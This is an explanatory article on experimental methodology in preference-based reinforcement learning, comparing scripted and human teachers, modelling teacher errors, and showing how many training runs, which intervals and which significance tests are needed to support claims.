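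Return is also quick and easy to measure repeatedly, because a scripted teacher answers immediately. When a person answered instead, one training run for the drone took 4 hours and 43 minutes, so ten would take about 47 hours.

The scripted teacher's speed let Lee and colleagues test PEBBLE's components separately on the Quadruped. They removed its initial exploration, then the step that recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward model changes. They also compared three ways of choosing pairs and several clip lengths, averaging each result over ten training runs. Recalculating old rewards helped a good deal, and longer clips were more useful than single steps. The same tests with human teachers would have taken far more time than most research groups could spare. Metcalf and colleagues, who had both scripted and human answers to compare, likewise concluded that scripted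 ones are good enough for developing methods and testing their components.

Even in this role, return can be misleading. An algorithm that explores more widely than another may find a loophole sooner, and the extra reward will look like better use of feedback.

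## Scripted teachers and human teachers

When a paper uses both scripted and human teachers, its averages usually come from the scripted one, and its claims about people are based on a much smaller experiment.

### One human run per task

In their graphs, Christiano and colleagues compared a single human-taught run per task with the average of several scripted-teacher runs, five for each of eight robot tasks and three for each of seven Atari games. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm gave most of the human answers, but because time was short, one of the researchers taught the Half-Cheetah and the Reacher, a simulated arm that has to point at a target.

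The paper concludes that human feedback is typically only slightly less effective than scripted feedback. On most of the robot tasks, it was between half as efficient and equally efficient. In the games, a human run often did about as well as scripted runs that used 40 per cent fewer answers. That conclusion seems fair as a rough summary of fifteen tasks, but the results for individual tasks are much less certain. If human and scripted teachers were equally good, the one human run on a task would still beat all five scripted runs one time in six, since each of the six runs would be equally likely to do best. Over eight tasks, the chance of this happening at least once would be 77 per cent.

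On one robot task, the four-legged Ant, the run with human feedback did clearly better than the runs with scripted feedback. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward was easier to learn from because they had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the Ant stood upright. This is plausible, but it would mean the advantage came from the instructions, which a scripted teacher could also have applied.

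Accidents also matter more when there is only one run. The Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. In the game Q*bert, the human-taught agent never got past the first level. The paper suggests that this is because short clips of Q*bert are confusing, which may be right, but a single unlucky run would produce the same result.

More human runs would not have cost much. By the paper's estimate, a run on an Atari game cost about $36 for five hours of human answers at the US minimum wage, plus about $25 for computing. Matching the scripted teachers' three runs per game would have taken two more human runs on each of the seven games, at a total cost of about $850. Finding and scheduling the contractors was probably harder than paying for the runs.

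The imbalance is smaller in some newer work. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough reward and uses comparisons to correct it. The paper tests this method with scripted teachers on eight tasks, with ten runs each, and with human teachers on one task, in which a robot arm opens a window. Five volunteers made the comparisons, and the human results average five runs with 400 comparisons each. But the interface showed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference", so an unsure volunteer could pick the clip with the higher number, as a scripted teacher does.

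### How a scripted teacher answers

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the benchmark reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. *B-Pref* makes this program more like a person by changing one thing at a time:

| Teacher | Change | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | The clip with the larger total is only more likely to win | A one-point lead wins 73 per cent of the time |
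| Mistaken | The program reverses some answers at random | 10 per cent of answers |
| Short-sighted | Later steps count for more | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
| Skipping | The program gives no answer if both clips are poor | Both totals are below a threshold |
| Tying | The program declares a tie if the clips are close | The totals differ by less than a threshold |

An extended Bradley-Terry formula covers the first three rows. For a clip of $H$ steps with benchmark rewards $r_1, \dots, r_H$,

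$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A} + e^{\beta R_B}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

and the program then reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$. If $\beta$ is 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the larger total wins every time. The stochastic teacher has $\beta = 1$, so it errs mainly on close pairs. The mistaken teacher has $\epsilon = 0.1$ and is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. Short-sightedness comes from $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65 per cent of the weight.

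The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. If a policy averages 600 points over 1,000 steps, it averages 30 over a 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. The skipping teacher passes over any pair in which both clips score below 3, and the tying teacher calls a tie when the scores are less than 3 points apart.

The benchmark's main finding, from ten runs per condition, is that wrong answers from the teacher do the most harm. PEBBLE and the rebuilt version of Christiano's method did fairly well with perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On the Quadruped, skips and ties gave better results than perfect answers, presumably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists.

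Cao and colleagues found a steeper drop on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. An existing feedback method succeeded 16 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of answers were wrong, and 2.3 per cent of the time when 15 per cent were wrong. Their own method did well with 10 per cent wrong when it started from a good rough reward, but no version succeeded more than 49 per cent of the time with 15 per cent wrong. A result from a perfect teacher is therefore a poor guide to the result with a person who gets one in every seven or eight answers wrong.

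All of these simulated teachers treat the benchmark reward as the right answer, so none of them represents a person who wants something else. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) goes a little further by giving each scripted user different weights for three features of a movement, then adding random errors in the style of *B-Pref*. These users disagree with one another, but only over features that the researchers picked.

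### Errors with a pattern

People probably make more mistakes on some clips than on others, such as when two clips look alike or a ball is half hidden behind a goalpost. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) wrote scripted teachers whose chance of error depends on the clips. Some err more when two movements are similar, some according to how hard the motors are working, and some on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. The researchers trained agents on these answers with RIME, a feedback method designed to detect and correct wrong answers, using error rates from 10 to 40 per cent and five runs per setting.

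The pattern of errors could matter as much as their number. With 30 per cent of answers wrong, the Half-Cheetah averaged 473 points when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on pairs the reward model was uncertain about. RIME looks for answers that contradict the reward model's predictions, and an error on an uncertain pair contradicts them only weakly. Other patterns did less damage than random errors. With 40 per cent wrong, the Walker averaged 120 points with random errors and 360 when the errors fell on similar movements, where either answer is nearly right. For the same reason, a vision-language model that got 46 per cent of its answers wrong could still be used to train a cart to balance a pole.

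Li and colleagues report that, at an error rate of 10 per cent, patterned errors were harder to learn from than random ones 83 per cent of the time. That is 20 of 24 comparisons, but they share only three sets of random-error runs, one for each simulated body, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be. All eight patterned teachers did worse than random errors on the Quadruped, but this could be because the five random-error runs happened to go well. Those runs varied widely, with a mean of 575 points and a standard deviation of 270.

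The patterns are also guesses about the mistakes people make. Li and colleagues leave measuring how often non-experts make them to future user studies.

### Fifty people per pair of clips

Metcalf and colleagues compared scripted answers with those of a large crowd. They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 answers about the Walker standing, walking and running. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback, the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the most common answer became the label. The reward model then learned from 100 of the labelled pairs. The researchers also trained comparison agents in the same way, using a scripted teacher that made no deliberate errors. They ran ten seeds per condition and scored every agent with the benchmark reward.

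| Normalised return | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to step 190,000, scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After step 190,000, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After step 190,000, scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents with scripted teachers and agents with human teachers performed almost equally well while they received feedback. After the feedback stopped, the agents with scripted teachers did slightly better at running and much better at standing.

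Metcalf and colleagues think people give worse feedback once the clips get close to the target behaviour, which makes the reward model less accurate on behaviour it hasn't seen. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their own finding that agreement within the crowd rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

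The human teachers may have been agreeing on something other than the benchmark reward. The scripted teacher has a built-in advantage because it answers from the same reward that later scores the agents. If the crowd's idea of good standing differs from the reward's, an agent that learns the crowd's idea loses points for it. The 0.61 for standing could mean that people taught badly or that they taught a different posture. Asking new people which of the finished agents stood better would have helped separate these explanations.

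In the first round, people and the script judged identical clips, which makes the comparison cleaner. After 20,000 further training steps, the human-taught agents led on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Yet the crowd's answers matched the script's on only 71, 75 and 58 per cent of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties: the crowd called some pairs equal, whereas the script always ranked one clip above the other, even when both showed aimless flailing. That is consistent with the Quadruped result in *B-Pref*.

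Selecting training data by agreement also worked poorly. When the researchers kept only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most, the normalised return for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs picked at random. Perhaps people agree most about pairs that are too obvious for the reward model to learn much from.

Metcalf and colleagues endorse scripted teachers for developing methods, but they warn that the finished agents' performance may not carry over to human teachers. The data support both conclusions for one simulated body and one feedback method.

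Each task had one set of crowd answers. For the ten seeds, the researchers drew ten random samples of 100 pairs from that set after each round, so any two samples shared at least half their pairs on average. The spread between runs therefore reflects the choice of pairs and randomness in training, and doesn't show how much the result would change with a different crowd. The results also don't describe a single teacher, because each label pools 50 votes. Agreement was barely above chance in the first round, so one person's answers would have been much noisier.

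*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares scripted and human answers on seven sets of recorded behaviour, with five seeds each. The average score is 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human answers, and the largest gap is on a Walker dataset, at 108.1 against 90.8. The human answers for the walking and hopping tasks came from the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, and those for the robot-arm tasks came from four participants. Because the five seeds use the same answers, they show how much results vary between training runs but not how much they vary between teachers.

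### What a claim about human feedback needs

A claim that human feedback produces some behaviour covers teachers as well as training runs, so the evidence needs a sample of both. Suppose that the average return varies between teachers with a standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and that runs with the same teacher vary with a standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $T$ teachers and $n$ runs divided equally among them, the standard error of the overall average (its typical distance from the true value) is

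$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}}$$

If the standard deviations between teachers and between runs with the same teacher are both 100 points, ten runs with one teacher give a standard error of 105, and ten teachers with one run each give 45. A researcher who saw only the spread between the ten single-teacher runs would calculate a standard error of about 32 and would think the experiment was more precise than it is.

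Each teacher therefore needs a separate training run. If ten people share the answering in one run, as some of Christiano's contractors did, they still produce only one agent. The number of teachers needed depends on how much they differ, and *Uni-RLHF* warns that the number of annotators and the experimental set-up can change final performance significantly.

The human teachers should not be the paper's authors, who know what is hard for the reward model to learn and want the method to work. In the demonstrations by Lee and colleagues, the authors also decided what counted as a natural walk. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites work on language tasks by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers and hired labellers agreed on 38 per cent of answers in one task and 46 per cent in another. The researchers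 agreed among themselves only 60 per cent of the time. People may agree more about walking than about summarising, but a paper has to measure agreement to show this. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues also found that the studies they surveyed generally used fewer than 20 labellers, and that many papers don't mention who gave the feedback.

A paper should print its instructions to participants in full, because they determine what the result means. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants taught a robot to carry a mug. Before the participants answered any questions, the researchers told them the four objectives and showed them three movements chosen under the true reward. This suits a test of how well questions convey a known goal, but it couldn't show what people would prefer on their own. The same applies to the Walker. If the instructions ask for a gait that uses both legs, success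 shows that feedback can convey a request. A study can show that people's ordinary taste leads to a natural gait only if its instructions don't mention the legs.

Papers should also report how often teachers agree with one another, and how often each teacher gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. A few wrong answers can ruin a training run, so these figures help explain a failure. High agreement does not guarantee a good agent, as the crowd's last rounds showed.

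The hours people spend answering matter, as well as the number of comparisons, because some questions are harder than others. A method that needs half as many answers saves no time if each takes twice as long. Kompatscher and colleagues handled this well in a user study of their interface. They fixed the answering time at seven rounds of three minutes with each tool, then counted the answers and the mistakes. They also reported that sessions lasted about two hours and that participants received a 30-euro voucher. All ten participants had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for novices.

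At that rate, ten participants cost 300 euros. Each of Lee and colleagues' demonstrations took at most an hour of human time, so having ten outside teachers each train a Walker would have taken about ten hours of answering in total.

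## How much results differ between training runs

Two training runs with the same settings can produce agents that behave quite differently, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. Researchers first studied this in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a written reward instead of a teacher. Their results matter for feedback methods because these methods train their policies with the same algorithms.

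### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten Half-Cheetahs with TRPO, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots. They changed only the random seed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

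That p-value is hard to take literally. The two groups differed only by chance, and a valid test on a random split would give a result this extreme about once in 600 tries. Henderson and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they chose among the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. They also averaged the test over all of training instead of comparing the finished agents once. The experiment shows that two five-run averages can differ this much by luck, but not how often they do.

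Anyone comparing a new method with an old one has to decide which runs to include. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only their best few runs, or averaged fewer than five. In one of their own comparisons, on the Walker task with five runs each, one algorithm scored 44 per cent more than another. The 95 per cent interval for that advantage ran from −81 to +112 per cent, so even a gap that large did not establish which algorithm was better.

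Settings that researchers often treat as details made an even bigger difference. With the PPO algorithm, changing the policy network from two layers of 64 units each to two layers of 400 and 300 units lowered the Half-Cheetah's average return from 2,201 to −1,180. The same change raised the return of another algorithm, DDPG, from 4,198 to 5,579, so a setting that suits one method can greatly worsen another's results.

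The choice of software mattered too. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO with the same settings, five times each:

| Version of TRPO | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The version that did worst on the Half-Cheetah did best on the Hopper. Extra runs don't help here, since they only measure the same version more precisely. This matters whenever a paper compares its method with an older one that the researchers have rebuilt, as Lee and colleagues did when they put Christiano's method on top of PPO. The error bars reflect chance differences between runs of the rebuilt version, but not the possibility that someone else's version would have done better. Henderson and colleagues recommend checking that a rebuilt method at least matches the results its inventors published.

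### Many games, and the best of ten agents

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, looked at variation within a trained agent as well as between agents. They trained ten agents for each combination of three standard algorithms and five Atari games, then had each agent play 100 games. All five Atari games were among the seven that Christiano and colleagues had used.

In Breakout, one algorithm's scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. Clary and colleagues report an average of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but individual scores varied much more than that small standard error might suggest. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of individual scores was about 100 points.

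For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the average of 2,425 was among the scores its agents were least likely to get, because each agent's scores formed two clusters and the average fell between them. Space Invaders scores also formed two clusters, but only when the researchers pooled all ten agents. Testing one Q\*bert agent for long enough would therefore reveal both clusters, but testing a single Space Invaders agent for any length of time could still give a misleading idea of the algorithm.

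Clary and colleagues also warn against training several agents and reporting only the one with the highest score. The highest score is usually due partly to luck, so it overstates the agent's ability. Suppose ten agents are equally good at Breakout and each plays ten test games. With a standard deviation of 100 points per game, an agent's ten-game average typically differs from its true average by about 32 points, and the best of the ten will appear about 49 points better than it is. Selection alone would therefore produce an apparent 23 per cent improvement on an average of 209. Choosing by the highest single game is worse, because it favours erratic agents.

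Testing the chosen agent on new games removes this bias, and running a trained agent takes far less computing than training another. The new score is fair for that agent, but the best of ten agents still isn't typical of the method, so a paper that shows its best agent also needs to report the other nine.

Even a statistically significant result from one trained agent may not hold in the next training run. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares language-model agents trained with either a reward for accuracy or a reward for faithful reasoning, with three runs for each. Its dependence gap measures whether an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning. The gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. Every run's gap was statistically significant compared with its own controls, including the negative one. The average gap was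 about 0.06 higher with the faithfulness reward, but the three accuracy runs alone spanned 0.18. A researcher with one run of each could have reported a large advantage for the faithfulness reward or a small one for the accuracy reward.

### Rebuilding Christiano's method

These studies used written rewards. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes how one programmer rebuilt Christiano's feedback method as a side project.

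Rahtz got three tasks to work. With a scripted teacher, agents learned to move a dot to the centre of a square and to play Pong. With a human teacher, an agent learned to stay level with other cars in Enduro. This version of Enduro had a time limit, so the weather never changed and the agent didn't face the new backgrounds that had confused the original agent. The project didn't include the simulated robots, so it didn't reproduce the backflip.

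The rebuilt method was also simpler than the original, using one reward model instead of three and requesting comparisons at a constant rate. It picked pairs of clips at random because early experiments suggested that training succeeded more often with random pairs than with pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The basic idea evidently works on these tasks without all the refinements.

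Rahtz had allowed three months, intended as a pessimistic estimate, but took eight. The cloud computing cost about $850, on top of time on a university cluster. Most of the work was debugging. Training once failed for a couple of months because Rahtz had forgotten to put the reward model's inputs on a standard scale. The reward model still predicted the teacher's answers well, which hid the fault. Later, Rahtz corrected a mistake in how the reward model handled pairs of clips, and the correction stopped the agents from learning, although the predictions looked just as accurate. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will learn from it.

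Near the end of the project, Rahtz was having trouble getting the dot task to work and ran three more copies of a job that had succeeded. Only one of the three succeeded, which was the biggest surprise of the project.

Suppose a method succeeds in one run out of three, and a programmer makes a change that doesn't affect its success rate. If the programmer compares one run from before the change with one from after it, there is a 44 per cent chance (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) that one succeeds and the other fails, which would wrongly suggest that the change had helped or hurt. The same problem affects published comparisons with one run on each side, and the original paper's human-taught results, which come from a single run per task.

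Repeating each experiment made every idea more expensive to test. Each of Rahtz's Pong runs took about ten hours and cost about $5, so three seeds cost $15. A university laboratory can afford that. The waiting is probably a bigger deterrent, especially when a person has to answer the questions.

### What feedback adds

A feedback method has all the variation between training runs of its underlying algorithm, plus some of its own. One source of this added variation is the reward model, whose weights start out random, so it assigns arbitrary rewards before anyone has given feedback.

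Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, examined initial rewards with a version of PEBBLE on small grids. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and a scripted teacher preferred paths that stayed closer to the goal. Agents whose seeds happened to give high initial rewards near the goal did much better than agents whose initial rewards were high elsewhere.

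The random initial rewards can affect the final policy in two ways. They influence where the agent goes at first, and therefore which clips the teacher sees. They also influence which reward the program learns, since many different rewards fit a small number of answers and fitting starts from the random ones. To address this, Verma and Kambhampati train the reward model to give every visited state the same reward before the first question. They report higher returns and less variation between runs than with most other starting points. But they used only three runs per condition, which is very few for a claim about variation, and it isn't clear how much the effect matters for a simulated body with far more states.

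Results in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* suggest that rewards can differ a lot without much effect on the policy. The researchers fitted eight reward models to the same human answers about a robot arm in a kitchen, then measured how well each learned reward correlated with the benchmark reward. The average correlation was 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so some correlations must have been negative. Yet the resulting agents had fairly similar returns, averaging 50.5 with a standard deviation of 6.4. These agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which probably limited how much a bad reward could affect them, and agents that explore for themselves don't have that protection.

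Results also vary with the choice of clips. With a budget of a few hundred questions, the teacher sees only a tiny part of what the agent does, so the selection affects which situations the reward model has to extrapolate to. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms and found that learning with fresh feedback was "quite sensitive" to which comparisons the program sampled.

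Teachers vary too, both in taste and in which answers they get wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* deliberately reversed some human answers about the Hopper. One existing method scored 108 with no reversals, 100 with 10 per cent reversed, 29 with 20 per cent and 55 with 40 per cent. The score at 20 per cent is more likely to be lower because that set included some particularly damaging reversals, or because those eight runs were unlucky, than because doubling the errors helped.

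All these differences can grow during training, because the teacher's early answers change the policy and therefore what the next clips show. If those answers favour a mediocre way of doing the task, the teacher may use the remaining comparisons to choose between slightly better and slightly worse versions of it, since the teacher can't prefer a behaviour that never appears in a clip.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, give an example from a simple navigation task. Two methods started with the same four answers, and both learned a reward that favoured the upper left of the map, although the best region was elsewhere. QPA, which trains a single agent and asks about its current behaviour, was still stuck in the upper left after 20 answers. Their own method, which trains three agents and rewards them for going to different places, had found a way to the best region by then.

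Driss and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often an agent gets stuck. They also report that the standard deviation of QPA's return over five runs fell from 165 points with four answers to 24 with ten, as one would expect if later answers can correct a bad start. But PEBBLE's standard deviation on the same task didn't shrink (66 points with four answers and 71 with ten), so more feedback doesn't reliably reduce variation. Papers that promote a method for needing few answers may be testing it under the conditions where chance affects results most.

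Some of the variation between runs comes from sources other than the feedback. In another Hopper experiment in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, agents trained on human answers averaged 80.5, with a standard deviation of 48.1 over eight runs. Agents trained on the benchmark reward averaged 80.8, with a standard deviation of 44.5, so most of the variation would probably have remained with perfect feedback. Researchers can easily check this by running the same number of seeds with the benchmark reward, and many already have those runs because they need them for comparison.

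A new seed changes the initial reward model and, if the agent collects its own experience, usually the clips too, but it doesn't change the teacher.

### Recent practice

The table covers seven feedback papers from 2025 and 2026. They came from existing leads and two searches of a preprint archive, not from a systematic survey, so the counts shouldn't be read as rates for the field.

| Work | Runs per condition | Teacher | Error bars | Main measure |
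|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driss and colleagues | 10, or 5 for navigation | Scripted | Standard deviation | Return |
| *Similarity as Reward Alignment* | 8 | Recorded human answers, some reversed | Standard deviation | Return |
| Cho and colleagues | 4 | A trained program | A ± figure that the caption doesn't define | Success rate |
| Adikari and colleagues | 5 | Scripted, with the authors in a separate test | Standard error | Return |
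| *Video-Based Optimal Transport* | 5 | Scripted and human | Standard deviation | Task score |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | Scripted, with recorded human answers for robot arms | Standard deviation | Return, or success rate on one task |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | Scripted, with errors | Standard deviation | Return |

The entry for Yang refers to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, in which Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train an agent on recorded behaviour without any reward, then use comparisons to pick out the behaviour the teacher wants.

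Studies in this area usually use five runs, the same number as in each half of Henderson's experiment. The 2025 papers by Merk, Kompatscher and Cao and their colleagues used between three and ten runs.

Whether five runs are enough depends heavily on the task. In one set of results from Yang and colleagues, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.5 points for a Quadruped learning to stand and 268 for a point learning to reach the bottom left of a map, both on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Five runs are ample for the first task but leave the second result very uncertain. If a paper uses the same number of runs for every task, some of its results will be much more reliable than others, and an average over tasks can hide this.

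Cho and colleagues report the highest average that their four runs reached during testing. Picking the best moment inflates a score for the same reason that picking the best agent does. They do this for every method, which is fairer than doing it only for their own, but the comparison is still biased if some methods fluctuate more, because those methods' scores are inflated more.

The human evidence is also less varied than it appears, because some papers reuse answers collected for earlier projects. *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, *Video-Based Optimal Transport* and the paper by Yang and colleagues all take some of their human answers from the collection that Kim and colleagues released in 2023. *PrefMoE* (2026), which proposes a new kind of reward model, also reuses earlier answers. Sharing answers saves a lot of labour and makes methods easier to compare. But if the people who gave the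 answers had unusual taste or made unusual mistakes, that could affect every paper that uses them.

All seven papers in the table rely on return, task scores or success rates for their main results. A success rate at least counts actual events, such as a drawer opening, but it doesn't describe how the arm moved. Adikari and colleagues make the clearest attempt to report behavior separately, but their descriptions of gaits come from a single run.

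## How many runs are needed and how to report them

Since each training run produces only one agent, a test of a feedback method has to count runs rather than rollouts.

Suppose a researcher trains three Walkers, tests each on 100 rollouts, and finds that they average 900, 850 and 400 points out of 1,000. The overall mean is 717. If each Walker scores about the same in all its rollouts, and the researcher treats the 300 rollouts as independent, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 691 to 742. That interval is too narrow to be believable, because no Walker averaged close to 717 and a fourth might well score 400 again. The interval calculated from the three run averages is 33 to 1,401.

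Averages of runs can also be wrongly counted as independent results. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* compares its method with three others on six tasks, with four rates of wrong answers per task, and tests the 24 differences from each method together. Against the method of Kim and colleagues, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the methods were equally good) is 0.0065. But the four results from one task tend to go the same way, so they aren't independent. Averaging them within each task leaves six differences, five of which favour the new method, and the same test then gives 0.06. For the other two methods, the p-values rise from 0.0016 and 0.0011 to 0.03 and 0.06. The advantage may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from only six tasks.

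### Intervals for an average

For $n$ training runs with mean score $\bar{M}$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard 95 per cent interval is

$$\bar{M} \pm t_n \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The fraction is the standard error. The multiplier $t_n$ allows for $s$ being an estimate. Patterson and colleagues give its value as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten, approaching 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The three Walkers have a standard deviation of 275, so the standard error is 275/√3, or 159, and the interval extends 684 points either side of 717, from 33 to 1,401. The upper end exceeds the maximum score of 1,000 because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread of scores and ignores the maximum. Even cut off at 1,000, the interval covers nearly the whole scale.

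If the standard deviation stayed at 275, more runs would narrow the interval like this:

| Training runs | Multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | ± 684 |
| 5 | 2.776 | ± 342 |
| 10 | 2.262 | ± 197 |
| 20 | 2.093 | ± 129 |

A paper that uses the standard error as its error bar would show ± 159 for the three Walkers. Under the same assumptions, a bar of that size contains the true mean only 58 per cent of the time, so readers need to know which kind of bar is shown.

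*CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, shows a similar pattern in real results. Averaged over eight tasks, the interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two of the tasks, though, it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. Similar results from three runs are therefore weak evidence that a task is predictable.

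A standard deviation can also hide failed runs. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pendulum task on which 30 per cent of PPO's training runs failed and scored about 0, yet the range of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include those scores. The paper recommends reporting a range between percentiles instead. With five or ten runs, printing every score is simpler.

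### Comparing counts of good runs

Many behaviour claims depend on a yes-or-no judgement of each run. For example, a researcher might count a run as good if its Walker uses both legs in at least 45 of 50 test rollouts.

Fisher's exact test is a way to compare two such counts. Suppose all three runs with feedback are good and all three runs without it are bad. If the training method made no difference, the three good runs could have been any three of the six. There are 20 possibilities, and two of them put all the good runs in one group, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Other counts work the same way:

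| Good runs, first method | Good runs, second method | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.18 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.0055 |

With three runs per method, the p-value cannot fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With one run per method, which is all that the two strips of PEBBLE Walkers show, the p-value is always 1.

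Five runs of each method can be enough, but one unlucky run can change the result. If one method has five good runs out of five and the other has one, the p-value is 0.048. If the first has only four, it is 0.21. Even if the true rates of good runs were 90 and 10 per cent, an experiment of this size would get a p-value below 0.05 only 74 per cent of the time. Detecting a difference between 90 and 50 per cent with reasonable reliability requires roughly 25 runs of each method.

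A count of successful runs from one method also needs an interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this properly. It uses 50 training runs and records whether each one reaches a later stage of the task in most test episodes. The interval for the chance that a new run will succeed is 92.9 to 100 per cent if all 50 runs succeed, and 0 to 7.1 per cent if none do.

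### Planning the number of runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend choosing the number of runs by power analysis, which means calculating how likely an experiment is to detect a difference of a given size. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the researcher wants to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two methods, the usual approximation for the number of runs per method is

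$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 100 points, detecting a difference of 100 points takes 16 runs per method. Halving the difference to 50 points roughly quadruples the number of runs, to 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to the reinforcement learning of language models and finds that detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, while a gain of two takes about a hundred.

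Colas and his co-authors compared two versions of the DDPG algorithm on the Half-Cheetah task. After five runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, and the p-value from Welch's t-test, which allows the two versions' scores to have different spreads, was 0.1. With a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, an experiment of that size had a 51 per cent chance of missing a real difference that large. Ten runs each reduced the chance to 19 per cent. For a two-sided test, the same formula gives 68 per cent with five runs each and 31 per cent with ten. When the researchers did ten runs each, they again found a difference, with a p-value of 0.0037.

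Their other example was a false positive. Two sets of five Half-Cheetah runs gave a p-value of 0.031, although both sets came from the same algorithm. Henderson's split of ten identically configured runs also showed that chance alone can produce such a difference, but Colas and colleagues measured how often it does. They repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more often than the intended 5 per cent.

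The weakest part of power analysis is the estimate of $\sigma$, which usually comes from a few pilot runs. Estimates from five runs are rough and tend to be too low. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, a plausible underestimate cuts the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They therefore advise doing at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. Few feedback papers do 20 runs even in the main experiment, so this advice is hard to follow. But several groups have published run-by-run scores for standard tasks, and researchers can take a standard deviation from those without doing new runs. It also makes sense to base $\Delta$ on the smallest difference that would matter, because a difference seen in a pilot is partly luck.

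### Disagreements about intervals and rankings

The bootstrap is a popular alternative to the t-interval because it doesn't assume a bell-shaped spread. A program draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the means. For the Walkers with 900, 850 and 400 points, this gives an interval of 400 to 900, far narrower than the t-interval of 33 to 1,401, mainly because a resampled mean can never fall outside the range of the observed scores.

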